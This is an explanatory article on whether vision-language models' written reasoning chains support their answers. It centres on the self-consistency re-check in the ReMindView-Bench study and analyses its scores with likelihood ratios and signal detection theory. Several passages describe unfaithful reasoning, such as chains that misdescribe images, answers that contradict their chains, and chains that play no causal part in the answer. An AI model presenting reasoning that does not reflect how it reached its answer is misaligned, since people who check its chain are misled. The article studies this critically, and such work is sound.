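# Asking a vision-language model whether its reasoning supports its answer

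## What it means for a reasoning chain to cohere with an answer

A vision-language model (VLM) is an AI system that takes images and text as input and produces text. Given a photograph and a question, it can answer at once or first write out intermediate steps, known as a reasoning chain, chain of thought or reasoning trace. The chain reads like an explanation of the answer, and people who test or rely on these models would like to use it as one. For that, the answer must at least follow from the steps.

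An easy way to look for such failures is to give the model the images, the question, its reasoning chain and its answer, and ask whether the answer follows from the chain. Xue, Liu and colleagues (2025) did this in *Reasoning Path and Latent State Analysis for Multi-view Visual Spatial Reasoning*, which introduced the benchmark ReMindView-Bench, and found that correct answers passed more often than wrong ones. Interpreting a pass as evidence about the answer or the model is harder than it looks, because several different properties are easy to confuse.

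### Questions that need several views

The questions in that study use multi-view input, meaning several still images of one scene taken from different camera positions or in different directions. A single image is enough to tell whether a chair in it is left of the table. With several images, the model also has to match objects across them, since a sofa seen from the front in one image and a sofa seen from behind in another may be the same sofa. It also has to change viewpoint, because "left" in one image can be "right" for someone standing across the room.

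Vision-language models are known to struggle with both matching overlapping views and converting between viewpoints. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2025) built *MMSI-Bench* from 1,000 hand-written questions, none answerable from one image alone, and found both failures among the four kinds of mistakes they identified. Humans scored 97%, and the best model at the time, GPT-5, scored 41.9%. The gap has since narrowed. *SpatialBrain* (2026) reports that the newer GPT-5.6-sol, answering directly, got 462 of the 1,000 questions wrong. Changing viewpoint still looks like the harder part. *SpatialSkill* (2026) compares models with people on City-Cube, another set of questions that span several views. On perspective taking, people score 87.4% and the best model 51.9%, while the gap is only about five points on questions that rely on world knowledge.

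*ViewFusion* (2026) points out that a written reasoning chain can look detailed even when it is based on an incomplete understanding of how the views fit together.

### Four properties and one room

A response is correct if its final answer matches the known right answer. It is coherent if the final answer follows from the written chain, whether or not either is true. The chain is grounded if its statements are true of the images, and causally faithful if it reflects what produced the answer. These four properties often occur together, but a response can have some without the others.

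Someone stands in the middle of a room and takes four photographs, turning on the spot. Frame 0 shows a bookcase. Frame 1, a quarter turn to the left of frame 0, shows a window. Frame 2, directly opposite the bookcase, shows the door. Frame 3, a quarter turn to the right of frame 0, shows an armchair. No object appears twice, so the prompt has to include the turns. The question is, "You are facing the door. Is the armchair on your left or on your right?"

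The correct answer is "left". When you face the bookcase, the armchair is on your right, so when you turn around to face the door, it is on your left. Here are five responses a model might give.

| Response | Chain | Answer | Correct | Coherent | Grounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One slip | The armchair is in frame 1. Facing the door, frame 1 is on my right. So the armchair is on my right. | Right | No | Yes | No |
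| Two slips | The armchair is in frame 1. Facing the door, frame 1 is on my left. So the armchair is on my left. | Left | Yes | Yes | No |
| Flipped answer | The same chain as in "One slip". | Left | Yes | No | No |
| Missed turn | The armchair is in frame 3, to the right of the bookcase. So it is on my right when I face the door. | Right | No | Yes | Partly |
| No slip | The armchair is in frame 3, to the right of the bookcase. The door is opposite the bookcase, so the sides swap. The armchair is on my left. | Left | Yes | Yes | Yes |

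A coherent chain with a correct answer can still be a bad chain. Both premises of "Two slips" are false, but its answer is correct because there are only two options, so the second mistake about sides cancels the first. Real models produce broadly similar chains. *Journey Before Destination* (Uppaal, Htut and colleagues, 2025) shows VLMs reaching right answers through steps that misdescribe the image, and also wrong answers after steps that describe it accurately.

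"Flipped answer" has real counterparts too. *Faithful GRPO* (Kancheti, Kanade and colleagues, 2026) gives the case of a model that reasons its way to "lamp", answers "box", and earns full marks because "box" is correct. A flipped answer is sometimes the better outcome. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) discusses planting a mistake in a model's chain on a question so easy that the model can answer it with no chain at all. The model can then give the right answer, which contradicts the chain, or the wrong answer, which follows from it. Most users would prefer the right answer, even though it makes the response incoherent.

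"Missed turn" shows that "follows from the chain" can be read in more than one way. The chain's first sentence is true, its second is a bad inference from the first, and the answer agrees with the second. Kancheti and colleagues describe their criterion as whether the chain entails the answer, but in practice a text-only judge model compares the chain's conclusion with the final answer, so "Missed turn" would pass. Cox and colleagues ask whether the conclusion follows from the stated premises, assuming those premises are true, and "Missed turn" could well fail that test. Neither reading seems wrong to me, but they would give different scores on the same data.

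For checking single responses, the narrower reading of coherence is the useful one. It covers only the final step from everything the chain asserts, including its own conclusions, to the answer. A bad inference within the chain therefore counts against the chain's truth rather than its coherence with the answer.

The table has no column for causal faithfulness because reading a chain cannot show whether it helped produce the answer. In the "No slip" example, the chain is true and supports the answer. But suppose that the model favours whichever option comes first, and would have answered "left" with any chain, or with a row of dots in its place. The chain would then have had no part in producing the answer. This is a realistic concern, since Cox and colleagues could often predict the final answers of small text-only models from their internal activity before the first word of the chain.

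Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, separate faithfulness in this causal sense from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. They argue that tests of faithfulness should not rely on human judgement of an explanation's quality, because anyone who could judge faithfulness would already understand the model. In one of their thought experiments, a system "explains" each decision by highlighting random content words in the input when the decision is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the nicer-looking explanations and make better decisions, yet the highlights would reveal nothing about how the system decided. Similarly, a check on reasoning chains could track correctness quite well without showing what caused the answers.

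### Two measurements called self-consistency

Xue and colleagues call their re-check "self-consistency prompting". The name can be confusing because most of the field uses "self-consistency" for an older technique that works on different material.

That technique comes from Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*. It starts with a prompt containing a few worked examples, so that the model writes a chain before each answer. Ordinarily the model would then produce one response, taking the most probable next word at every point. Wang and colleagues instead draw many responses at random from the model's output distribution, 40 in their main experiments. They extract the final answer from each response and keep the most frequent one. For sampled answers $a_1, \dots, a_m$, the chosen answer is

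$$\hat{a} = \arg\max_a \sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbb{1}(a_i = a),$$

where the indicator $\mathbb{1}(a_i = a)$ is 1 if sample $i$ gave answer $a$ and 0 otherwise. The chains do not appear in the formula. They help to produce the answers, and then the method throws them away.

In one of their examples, a 60-mile bike trip has a first stop after 20 miles and a second stop 15 miles before the end, and the task is to find the distance between the stops. The most probable response subtracts 20 from 60 and answers 40. Sampled responses subtract both numbers, by different routes, and agree on 25. The idea is that sound reasoning tends to converge on the same answer, while the many ways of being wrong lead to different ones. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, voting raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B model from 56.5% to 74.4%. The share of samples that agreed with the winning answer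 also correlated strongly with accuracy, so Wang and colleagues proposed it as a measure of the model's uncertainty.

Voting does not check the reasoning in the chains. In another of their examples, about whether Albany, Georgia is the most populous Albany in the United States, a sampled chain reaches the correct answer with population figures that are not exactly right, and its vote still counts in full.

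Later work has also weakened the premise that errors scatter across different answers. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, ran the same Qwen3 models with their reasoning mode on and off, and measured how often two wrong answers to one problem coincide. The rate was higher with reasoning on in all ten comparisons. For the 8-billion-parameter model on 500 mathematics problems, it rose from 0.38 to 0.51. The models were wrong less often with reasoning on, and the two effects roughly cancelled in overall accuracy. But where the most likely answer is wrong, drawing more samples makes self-consistency more likely to choose it, a failure that *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) documents on hard science questions.

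The re-check uses one response, without further sampling. A judge reads the chain and the answer and labels them consistent or inconsistent. In self-consistency prompting, the judge is the model that wrote the response. The re-check does not select a better answer or change the existing one.

Both procedures descend from a broader idea. Chen, Phang and colleagues (2023), in *Two Failures of Self-Consistency in the Multi-Step Reasoning of LLMs*, describe self-consistency as the requirement that no two statements from a system contradict each other. Voting looks for agreement between the answers of separate responses. The re-check looks for agreement between two parts of one response. These can diverge as far as one likes. Suppose a model answers the armchair question 40 times:

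- All 40 answers are "left", but 20 of the chains conclude "right". Agreement among samples is 100%, and half the responses are incoherent.
- Twenty answers are "left" and 20 are "right", each matching its own chain. Agreement is 50%, the lowest possible with two options, and every response is coherent.
- The model misses the turn every time, concludes "right" and answers "right". Both measures stand at 100%, and all 40 answers are wrong.

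The last case matters most for multi-view questions, where a model may repeat the same failure to change viewpoint on every attempt. Neither measure checks the model's reasoning or answer against the actual room.

Xue and colleagues mix the two meanings. Their background section cites Wang and colleagues and describes self-consistency prompting as aggregating multiple reasoning trajectories, but their experiment feeds a single trajectory back to the model. Because the methods differ, evidence that voting improves accuracy does not show that the re-check detects errors. From here on, "majority-vote self-consistency" means the sampling method, and "self-consistency prompting" means having a model re-check one response that it wrote.

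### What papers mean by "faithfulness"

Papers also use the word "faithfulness" in different senses. Zhao, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs*, use it to mean coherence, and note that this is weaker than Jacovi and Goldberg's sense. For Kancheti and colleagues, faithful reasoning is both coherent and grounded. Uppaal and colleagues use "visual faithfulness" to mean grounding, and apply it only to the steps that describe the image. Cox and colleagues keep to the causal sense.

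*On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (Parcalabescu and Frank, 2023) argues that even the tests other researchers designed for causal faithfulness measure self-consistency, because they compare one output with another. It also argues that self-consistency is necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness, since the process that generates an explanation may differ from the process that generates the answer. How to measure faithfulness remains an open question. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that different tests rest on different assumptions and can reach different conclusions.

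A high "faithfulness" score in one paper may therefore have little to do with a high score in another. Below, an answer is "coherent" if it follows from its chain. A chain is "grounded" if it is true of the images, and "causally faithful" only if it reflects what produced the answer. These terms are used whatever word the original paper used.

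## How the ReMindView-Bench study asks a model to check its own reasoning

The room with the bookcase and the armchair has one of the two layouts in ReMindView-Bench, the benchmark that Xue and colleagues released in December 2025. The benchmark has 50,000 multiple-choice questions about 100 computer-generated rooms and tests whether a VLM can work out the layout of a room from several images. Xue and colleagues used several methods, including self-consistency prompting, to find where the models' reasoning goes wrong.

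### The rooms and the questions

Xue and colleagues used a program called Infinigen to generate living rooms, dining rooms, kitchens, bedrooms and bathrooms, with ten sparse and ten cluttered rooms of each type. They then rendered the rooms in Blender, a 3D graphics program. Blender stores the positions of all the objects and cameras, so a script can compute the right answers without hand labeling. A final filter removes questions with tied distances or ambiguous directions.

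The benchmark has two kinds of image sets, 6,977 sets in total. In an object-centric set, the cameras surround one object and point at it, so the same things appear from several sides. In a view-centric set, the camera stays in one place and turns to face four directions, as in the armchair room, so the frames do not overlap.

The questions come from 22 templates about distances and directions. Some are simple for people, such as this sample from the dataset's documentation, *ReMindView-Bench Dataset*, "From the perspective of frame3, which object is the closest to you?" Others are about how the camera moved between two frames, or require the model to imagine standing where a sofa is and facing the same way as the sofa. Of the 40,000 questions that involve objects, 53.1% need an imagined change of position like this. Xue and colleagues count 81.3% of all the questions as needing information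 from more than one frame.

Because the questions were generated automatically, some are odd. For example, the question in the documentation's sample data row is which object is closest to the shell, and "shell" is one of the three options.

People who answered a sample of 660 questions got 81.5% right. The 15 VLMs mostly scored between 30% and 45%, or lower. That is not far from the roughly 32% expected from random guessing, since about half of the questions have four options and the rest have two or three. InternVL3.5-8B scored below chance, at 25.3%. Qwen2.5-VL-32B, the largest model in the self-consistency experiment, averaged 38.4% on object-centric sets and 36.4% on view-centric ones. With accuracy this low, a fair number of the correct answers are probably lucky, and a model can guess correctly whether or not its reasoning chain supports the answer.

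Xue and colleagues write that every model did worse on questions that need several frames, but their results table shows the opposite. On object-centric sets, for example, the table lists Qwen2.5-VL-32B at 39.2% on these questions and 31.7% on single-frame ones. Either the table's column labels or the written claim must be wrong.

The accuracy figures are also a year old, and newer models do far better on some questions of this kind. Suhas, Das and colleagues (2026), in *OneScene-Bench*, showed twelve models two views of a real scene and asked which of two objects was closer to a third. GPT-5.5 got 92.7% right. In another task, they edited something into one of the two images and asked whether both images could still show the same scene. The answer depends on whether the edited spot should be visible from the other camera. GPT-5.5 got 54.3% right on this task, all twelve models were close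 to the 50% expected from guessing, and two answered "yes" every time. Today's models would probably score higher on ReMindView-Bench, but they still have trouble working out what should match between two views.

### The first call: an answer in four phases

The re-check takes two calls to the model. In the first, the model answers the question, and Xue and colleagues' prompt divides the response into four numbered phases:

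1. Describe each frame separately, using eight directions such as "front" and "back-left", and always call the same object by the same name.
2. Work out where the cameras stood relative to one another.
3. Use the first two phases to reason about the question.
4. Give only the chosen option, with no explanation.

The prompt ends with a short sample response in this format.

In this constructed example, two frames from an object-centric set show a dining table. In frame 1, a chair stands to the right of the table. The camera for frame 2 is on the chair's side of the table, so the chair appears in front of the table. The table hides a low stool in frame 1, but frame 2 shows the stool to the right of the table. The question is, "From the perspective of frame 1, what is the spatial relationship of the stool to the table?" The options are A. left, B. right, C. front and D. behind.

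A good response would go like this:

1. In frame 1, the chair is to the right of the table. In frame 2, the chair is in front of the table, and the stool is to the right of the table.
2. The chair is on the right in frame 1 and nearest the camera in frame 2, so the second camera stood to the right of the table.
3. From there, the right-hand side of the table is its far side in frame 1. So the stool is behind the table.
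4. D. behind

Neither frame alone is enough to answer this question. Frame 1 does not show the stool, and frame 2 shows it from the wrong side. The second phase combines the two frames, and a mistake there will usually carry through to the answer.

### The second call: one label

Xue and colleagues then give the same model the images and the question again, along with phases 1 to 3 as the reasoning and phase 4 as the answer. They ask it to evaluate whether the final answer logically follows from the reasoning and to output one of two labels. "Consistent" means that the answer directly follows from the reasoning. "Inconsistent" means that the reasoning contradicts the answer, fails to support it or is unrelated to it. The model may not revise the reasoning, restate the question or the answer, or explain its label.

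The ban on revision makes sense because a model that first rewrote the chain might judge the improved version instead of the original. The consistency score is the percentage of responses labeled "Consistent".

The response about the stool should get "Consistent". Now suppose the model mistakenly places the second camera to the left of the table in phase 2. From there, the right-hand side of the table would be the side nearest the camera in frame 1. In phase 3, the model then concludes that the stool is in front of the table, and it answers "C. front". This answer is wrong, but it follows from the chain, so the label should again be "Consistent". A judge that follows the instructions will therefore not flag mistakes like this one, even though the benchmark is meant to expose them.

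It is less certain that the model would pass this response. "Directly follows from the reasoning" can be read in the same two ways as the "Missed turn" response about the armchair. If every step has to hold up, the slip in phase 2 would count against the response, because it does not fit the chair's positions in phase 1. Unlike the prompt used by Zhao and colleagues, this one also doesn't tell the judge to ignore whether the answer is right. The judge is also given the images, so it could reject a chain for misdescribing them. To the extent that the answer's correctness or the images affect the verdict, the label measures correctness or grounding as well as coherence.

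Calling the procedure a check of the model's "own" reasoning can also mislead. The second call works on text and gives the model no access to what happened inside it while it was producing the first response. Any other VLM could do the same check with the same inputs.

### The scores and Xue and colleagues' reading of them

Xue and colleagues ran the re-check on three sizes of Qwen2.5-VL, an open-weight family of models from Alibaba, with 3, 7 and 32 billion parameters. They report these consistency scores:

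| Answers | 3B model | 7B model | 32B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 64.8% | 74.1% | 83.6% |
| Wrong | 32.5% | 41.7% | 54.2% |
| All | 48.6% | 59.3% | 68.4% |

The first cell means that when the 3B model had answered correctly, it labelled its own response "Consistent" 64.8% of the time.

Correct answers pass more often than wrong ones at every model size, and the pass rate in every row rises as the models get larger. Xue and colleagues take the first pattern to show that successful reasoning usually rests on a coherent chain, while errors "often arise from internal contradictions" or from an unstable grasp of spatial relations. From the second, they infer that larger models are more accurate and also connect their reasoning to their decisions more reliably. They add that small models often write illogical chains even when the answer is correct. They sum up self-consistency as "a robust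 indicator of reasoning integrity and cognitive alignment", but in the appendix they describe the check more modestly, as a signal that complements accuracy.

Passing the check is associated with correct answers, but the claim that errors come from contradictions between the chain and the answer is harder to accept. More than half of the 32B model's wrong answers passed the check. If the labels are right, most of its wrong answers came with chains that supported them, so contradictions cannot explain most of its mistakes. The claim is more plausible for the 3B model, since about two thirds of its wrong answers failed the check. But a failed check does not show that incoherence caused the error. A model that fails to track the layout of the room may write a muddled chain and then guess, in which case that failure would cause both the muddled chain and the wrong answer.

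"Reasoning integrity" is an even stronger claim, because a chain with integrity would presumably have true premises and sound steps, and the prompt doesn't ask the model to check either. In the stool example, the response that put the camera on the wrong side of the table should pass as easily as the good one.

A result is normally called "robust" if it survives changes in the conditions. Xue and colleagues tested one family of models on one benchmark, with one wording of the prompt and with each model judging only itself. The rise with model size is hard to interpret because going from 3B to 32B changes both the writer and the judge. The 32B model may write more coherent responses, or it may just more readily label them "Consistent".

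### What the label can pick up

The label "Inconsistent" covers three different failures. In each row below, the chain about the stool goes well until the end of phase 3.

| Phase 3 ends with | Answer | Why the label is "Inconsistent" |
|---|---|---|
| So the stool is behind the table. | C. front | The reasoning contradicts the answer. |
| Frame 1 does not show the stool. | D. behind | The reasoning fails to support the answer. |
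| The chair is closer to the table than the stool is. | D. behind | The reasoning is unrelated to the answer. |

The consistency score counts three kinds of failure together. In the first, the model may have slipped when matching its conclusion to the list of options. In the second, its reasoning chain stops too early, and a longer chain might fix the problem. In the third, the model has answered a different question about distances. A 3B model that mostly stops early and a 7B model that mostly picks the wrong letter could get the same score, so someone trying to improve either model couldn't tell from the score which failure to fix.

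A finer set of labels might have helped, and other researchers have tried something similar on text. In *Self-Contradictory Reasoning Evaluation and Detection*, Liu, Sanyal and colleagues (2023) collected reasoning chains that GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B wrote for short pronoun puzzles. One puzzle asks who "she" is when a cleaner gets mad at a farmer "because she brought lots of dirt". They had GPT-4 look for chains that did not properly support their answers, either by giving a single yes-or-no label or by answering separate questions about particular faults, with a formula combining the results.

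Liu and colleagues measured success with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed cases and false alarms. Asking about particular faults worked better than asking for a single label in five of six comparisons. The largest gain was from 0.23 to 0.63. The comparison is not quite fair, because the formula also includes whether the answer was correct, which probably explains some of the gain. Even so, GPT-4 remained a mediocre judge. On one set of puzzles where human annotators averaged 0.67, it scored 0.52 on GPT-3.5's chains with the finer questions and 0.25 with the single label. The sentences in those chains are much simpler than the ones in a chain about four views of a cluttered kitchen.

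The most common fault in most of Liu and colleagues' data was begging the question, where a chain of reasoning uses its conclusion as a premise. For a puzzle about an analyst who walked to the cashier "because she needed to make a deposit", one chain starts from the premise that the analyst is the one who needed to make a deposit and concludes that "she" is the analyst. The re-check in ReMindView-Bench would have trouble catching this fault. If phase 3 contains only the sentence "The stool is behind the table", the answer "behind" follows from it. A model could therefore raise its consistency score by always stating its answer at the end of phase 3, even without an argument for it.

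Xue and colleagues also write that the check can reveal "contradictions or drift" during the reasoning. An example of drift is a chain about the stool that correctly puts the second camera on the right in phase 2 but treats it as being on the left in phase 3, and so gives "front" as both its conclusion and its answer. One judge might label this chain "Consistent" because the answer agrees with phase 3, and another might label it "Inconsistent" because phase 2 points to a different answer. Even the label "Inconsistent" would not show that the error arose between phases 2 and 3, because the prompt forbids the model to add anything to the label, including the phase.

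The self-consistency check gives one label for the whole response, so it cannot support the abstract's claim that VLMs do well within single frames and much worse when they combine frames. Xue and colleagues cite both self-consistency prompting and another analysis as evidence for this claim. The other analysis can support such a claim because outside models graded each phase against the true layout of the room.

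The ban on explanations may also make the labels less reliable. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) tested language models as judges of other models' answers, first with a written explanation before each verdict and then with the verdict alone. On the harder of its two test sets, weaker models often became much less stable without the explanation. Qwen3-30B's stability fell by 52%, while strong models such as DeepSeek-V3 held steady or improved slightly. Those judges were rating the quality of answers, not deciding whether an answer follows from a chain. But if the result carries over, Qwen2.5-VL-3B's labels are probably affected, since it has a tenth of Qwen3-30B's parameters and has to decide, without writing out its reasoning, whether a long chain about several images supports its conclusion. Some of its "Inconsistent" labels on correct answers may be the judge's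 mistakes rather than faults in the chain.

### When the prompt supplies the alignment

The material to be checked also differs between the two kinds of image set. In an object-centric set, the model has to work out the camera positions from objects that appear in more than one frame, as it did with the chair. It cannot do this in a view-centric set because the frames do not overlap, so Xue and colleagues state the turns in the prompt. These are the same turns as in the armchair room.

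The template for phase 2 repeats this information after the words "We know that", and the sample response copies it again. So a model that follows the template cannot get phase 2 wrong. In the armchair room, it would state the four directions correctly even if it couldn't interpret them. Phase 3 tests whether the model can apply the turns and account for left and right swapping when it faces the door.

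Xue and colleagues leave questions about camera positions out of the view-centric sets because the prompt would give the answers away. But they do not report separate consistency scores for the view-centric and object-centric sets. Separate scores would be informative because a view-centric chain has fewer places for a contradiction to arise, since one of its three phases of reasoning is true by default and the same in every response. In an object-centric chain, the model's account of the camera positions can contradict its descriptions of the frames or its final inference. If the view-centric responses scored higher, that might only be because the prompt supplied part of the chain.

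### Sample size and settings

Xue and colleagues do not report how many responses they put through the second call, or which questions these came from. They may well have used only a selection, since the overall scores are consistent with the other two rows only if about half of the answers were correct, and the 32B model's accuracy on the benchmark was below 40%.

The paper also doesn't give the decoding settings for either call, which determine whether the model always takes the most probable next word or picks randomly among likely ones. It mentions default parameters for the commercial models in the main benchmark, but for the open models, which include the Qwen family, it names only the type of graphics processor. If the second call involved random draws, the same response could be labeled "Consistent" on one run and "Inconsistent" on the next. The paper reports no repeat runs, error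 bars, or comparison with human labels for the scores. It also doesn't explain how a response counts if a phase is missing or if the model outputs something other than the two labels, which small models sometimes do.

The public code does not fill these gaps. The repository, pittisl's *ReMindView-Bench*, belongs to the University of Pittsburgh research group behind the paper. Its documentation lists scripts for generating the rooms, images and questions and for testing several models on them, but none for the second call. The maintainers write that they will add more evaluation scripts as they release them. The repository had 15 commits (saved sets of changes) in December 2025 and still had 15 in April 2026. The paper's submission history shows only the original version of 2 December 2025, and Xue and colleagues still listed it as a preprint on their own site in March 2026.

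Other researchers could repeat most of the experiment, because the models and questions are public and the paper prints both prompts. But they would have to choose their own sample and settings, so a different score would be hard to interpret.

The missing sample size matters more for comparing model sizes than for comparing correct and wrong answers. If each model's score came from 660 responses, the size of the sample that people answered, and half were correct, each percentage for correct or wrong answers would have a margin of error of about five points either way. Both main patterns would hold. With 100 responses per model, the margin would be about 14 points. The gap between correct and wrong answers would probably still be clear, but the differences of about ten points between one model size and the next could easily be noise. These margins assume that the questions are independent,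 but many share a room or even a set of images, so the true margins would be wider.

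## How the consistency scores relate to correct answers at three model sizes

Xue and colleagues report only the raw percentages. The gaps, ratios and probabilities here are calculated from their tables. They show how well a label predicts whether an answer is correct, provided the scores are accurate.

For each model, the hit rate $H$ is the share of correct answers that the model labeled "Consistent", and the false-alarm rate $F$ is the share of wrong answers that it labeled the same way.

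### The gap between correct and wrong answers

The simplest comparison subtracts one rate from the other:

- 3B: 64.8 − 32.5 = 32.3 points
- 7B: 74.1 − 41.7 = 32.4 points
- 32B: 83.6 − 54.2 = 29.4 points

To see what a gap of this size means, suppose someone gets one correct and one wrong response from the 3B model and has to pick the correct one. If they choose the one labeled "Consistent", and toss a coin when the labels match, they will be right 66% of the time (50% plus half the gap). The figure is also 66% for the 7B model and 65% for the 32B model, so by this measure the check is no better in the largest model than in the smallest.

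Xue and colleagues write that the discrepancy between correct and wrong answers is "particularly pronounced in smaller models". The differences in pass rate hardly support this, since the gap is the same in the two smaller models and only three points smaller in the 32B model. The ratios are mixed. A correct answer is 1.99 times as likely to pass as a wrong one in the 3B model and 1.54 times as likely in the 32B model, which fits the claim. But a wrong answer is 1.92 times as likely to fail as a correct one in the 3B model and 2.79 times as likely in the 32B model, which goes against it.

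The claim that small models often write inconsistent reasoning chains for correct answers has stronger support. The 3B model failed 35.2% of its correct answers on consistency, compared with 16.4% for the 32B model. But from 3B to 32B, the pass rate rose about as much for wrong answers as for correct ones.

### What each label is worth

Doctors use ratios like these, called likelihood ratios, to interpret diagnostic tests. Each label has its own:

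$$LR_{\text{consistent}} = \frac{H}{F}, \qquad LR_{\text{inconsistent}} = \frac{1-H}{1-F}$$

| Model | "Consistent" | "Inconsistent" |
|---|---|---|
| 3B | 64.8 / 32.5 = 1.99 | 35.2 / 67.5 = 0.52 |
| 7B | 74.1 / 41.7 = 1.78 | 25.9 / 58.3 = 0.44 |
| 32B | 83.6 / 54.2 = 1.54 | 16.4 / 45.8 = 0.36 |

A ratio of 1 would mean that the label carries no information about correctness. As the models get larger, the ratio for "Consistent" moves towards 1 and the ratio for "Inconsistent" moves away from it. The 32B model labels most of its responses "Consistent", including most of the wrong ones, so that label is weak evidence that an answer is correct. It labels few correct answers "Inconsistent", so that label is a better warning of a wrong answer than it is in the 3B model.

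All six ratios are modest by medical standards. *Bayes’ theorem, the ROC diagram and reference values*, a guide for clinical laboratories, notes that a positive diagnosis commonly requires a ratio of at least 3. *Data processing of qualitative results from an interlaboratory comparison*, a study of tests for a plant disease, uses a scale on which ratios of 2 to 5 or 0.2 to 0.5 produce only small changes in probability, and none of the "Consistent" ratios quite reaches 2.

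### From a label to a probability

The chance that a labeled answer is correct also depends on how often the model is right in the first place. Bayes' rule combines the two. It works with odds, meaning the probability of being right divided by the probability of being wrong:

$$\text{odds after the label} = \text{odds before the label} \times LR$$

The 3B model got 32.2% of the benchmark's questions right, so the odds that an answer is correct, before any label, are 0.322 / 0.678 = 0.475. A "Consistent" label multiplies these odds by 1.99 to give 0.947, a probability of 0.947 / 1.947, or 49%. An "Inconsistent" label multiplies the original odds by 0.52, which lowers the probability to about 20%.

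Applying the same steps to the other models gives the middle columns of this table. The last two columns are calculated for a model that is right half the time.

| Model | Benchmark accuracy | After "Consistent" | After "Inconsistent" | After "Consistent", from 50% | After "Inconsistent", from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 32.2% | 49% | 20% | 67% | 34% |
| 7B | 34.2% | 48% | 19% | 64% | 31% |
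| 32B | 37.5% | 48% | 18% | 61% | 26% |

At the benchmark's accuracy levels, an answer that passes the check is still slightly more likely to be wrong than right. The chance that a passing answer is correct is nearly the same at every model size, but this is a coincidence. The 32B model is more accurate overall, but a "Consistent" label raises the chance that its answer is correct by only 11 points, compared with 16 for the 3B model.

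Discarding every response labeled "Inconsistent" would keep 43% of the 3B model's responses and 65% of the 32B model's, with about the same accuracy among those kept. The filter would also discard fewer of the 32B model's correct answers. It is therefore more useful on the larger model.

An "Inconsistent" answer is less likely to be right than a random choice, whose accuracy Xue and colleagues put at 30.9%. But a failed check is no reason to trust the option the chain points to over the final answer. Cao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *CORA*, studied a similar question in Qwen vision-language models that they had trained with rewards for correct answers. They had GPT-5 extract the answer implied by each chain and compare it with the final answer. Where the two differed, the final answer was more often correct, though their tasks and training were different from those of Xue and colleagues.

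The 50% columns are there because about half of the judged answers seem to have been correct. An overall score is a weighted average of $H$ and $F$, and the weight on $H$ is the share of correct answers:

$$\text{share correct} = \frac{\text{overall} - F}{H - F}$$

For the 3B model, this is (48.6 − 32.5) / 32.3 = 49.8%. For the 7B and 32B models, it is 54.3% and 48.3%. At the models' benchmark accuracies, the overall scores would have been 42.9%, 52.8% and 65.2%, all lower than the published scores.

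Xue and colleagues may have drawn roughly equal numbers of correct and wrong responses. If so, the likelihood ratios still apply to the whole benchmark, because each rate is calculated within one group. *Likelihood ratios*, a guide for clinicians, similarly explains that the ratio does not depend on how common a disease is. But if they chose easier questions, the hit and false-alarm rates could differ on the rest of the benchmark, which would make the middle columns less reliable. Either way, 67% of the answers that pass in the 3B model's sample are correct, but it would be badly misleading to apply that figure to the whole benchmark.

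### A lower bar for "Consistent"

Pass rates rise with model size for both correct and wrong answers, while the gap between them stays about the same. Signal detection theory can separate the overall rise from the gap. It models the judge as assigning each response an internal value for how well the chain supports the answer. These values vary, but they are higher on average for correct answers. The judge outputs "Consistent" when the value is above some threshold.

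Sensitivity, written $d'$, is the distance between the average impressions for correct and wrong answers, measured in standard deviations. The criterion, $c$, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between those averages. It is negative when the judge readily outputs "Consistent". Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, describe the use of $d'$ for people who judge their own answers, and *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) gives both formulas:

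$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\bigl(z(H) + z(F)\bigr)$$

Here $z(p)$ is the point on a standard bell curve that has a share $p$ of the area to its left, so $z(50\%)$ is 0.

| Model | $z(H)$ | $z(F)$ | Sensitivity $d'$ | Criterion $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 0.38 | −0.45 | 0.83 | 0.04 |
| 7B | 0.65 | −0.21 | 0.86 | −0.22 |
| 32B | 0.98 | 0.11 | 0.87 | −0.54 |

Sensitivity barely changes with model size, but the criterion moves by more than half a standard deviation. With its own sensitivity and the 3B model's criterion, the 32B model would have passed 65.5% of its correct answers and 31.8% of its wrong ones, almost exactly the 3B model's scores. On this reading, the size trend arises mostly because larger models use a looser threshold for outputting "Consistent".

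*Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (Park, Meyerson and colleagues, 2026) describes a $d'$ of about 0.5 as low, 1.0 as moderate, and 2.5 or above as near-perfect. Models answered trivia questions and were asked in a separate conversation whether they knew the answers. The text-only Qwen2.5 models scored 0.20, 0.29 and 0.64 at 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, so sensitivity did rise with size in this test. Three commercial models scored between 0.68 and 0.95.

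Their results also show why a separate measure of sensitivity is useful. Gemini 3 Flash's self-assessments matched its performance 91% of the time, the best of the three commercial models, but its $d'$ was the lowest. It answered "yes" to 96% of the questions and got 93% of them right, so most of the matches required no ability to distinguish questions it would get right from those it would get wrong.

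### Better chains or a more lenient judge

The 32B model's lower criterion $c$ could reflect either a more lenient threshold or more coherent responses, because the formulas would give the same $c$ in both cases. If the responses were more coherent, the impressions would be stronger for all of them, and more would pass an unchanged threshold.

Other studies offer some evidence that better chains are part of the explanation. *Variation in Verification* (2025) tested text models as judges of other models' solutions. On mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-72B caught 68% of the wrong solutions by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those by the stronger Qwen3-32B. The judge was the same, so the difference came from the solutions. Weak models tended to contradict themselves, while strong ones carried an early mistake through a well-ordered solution.

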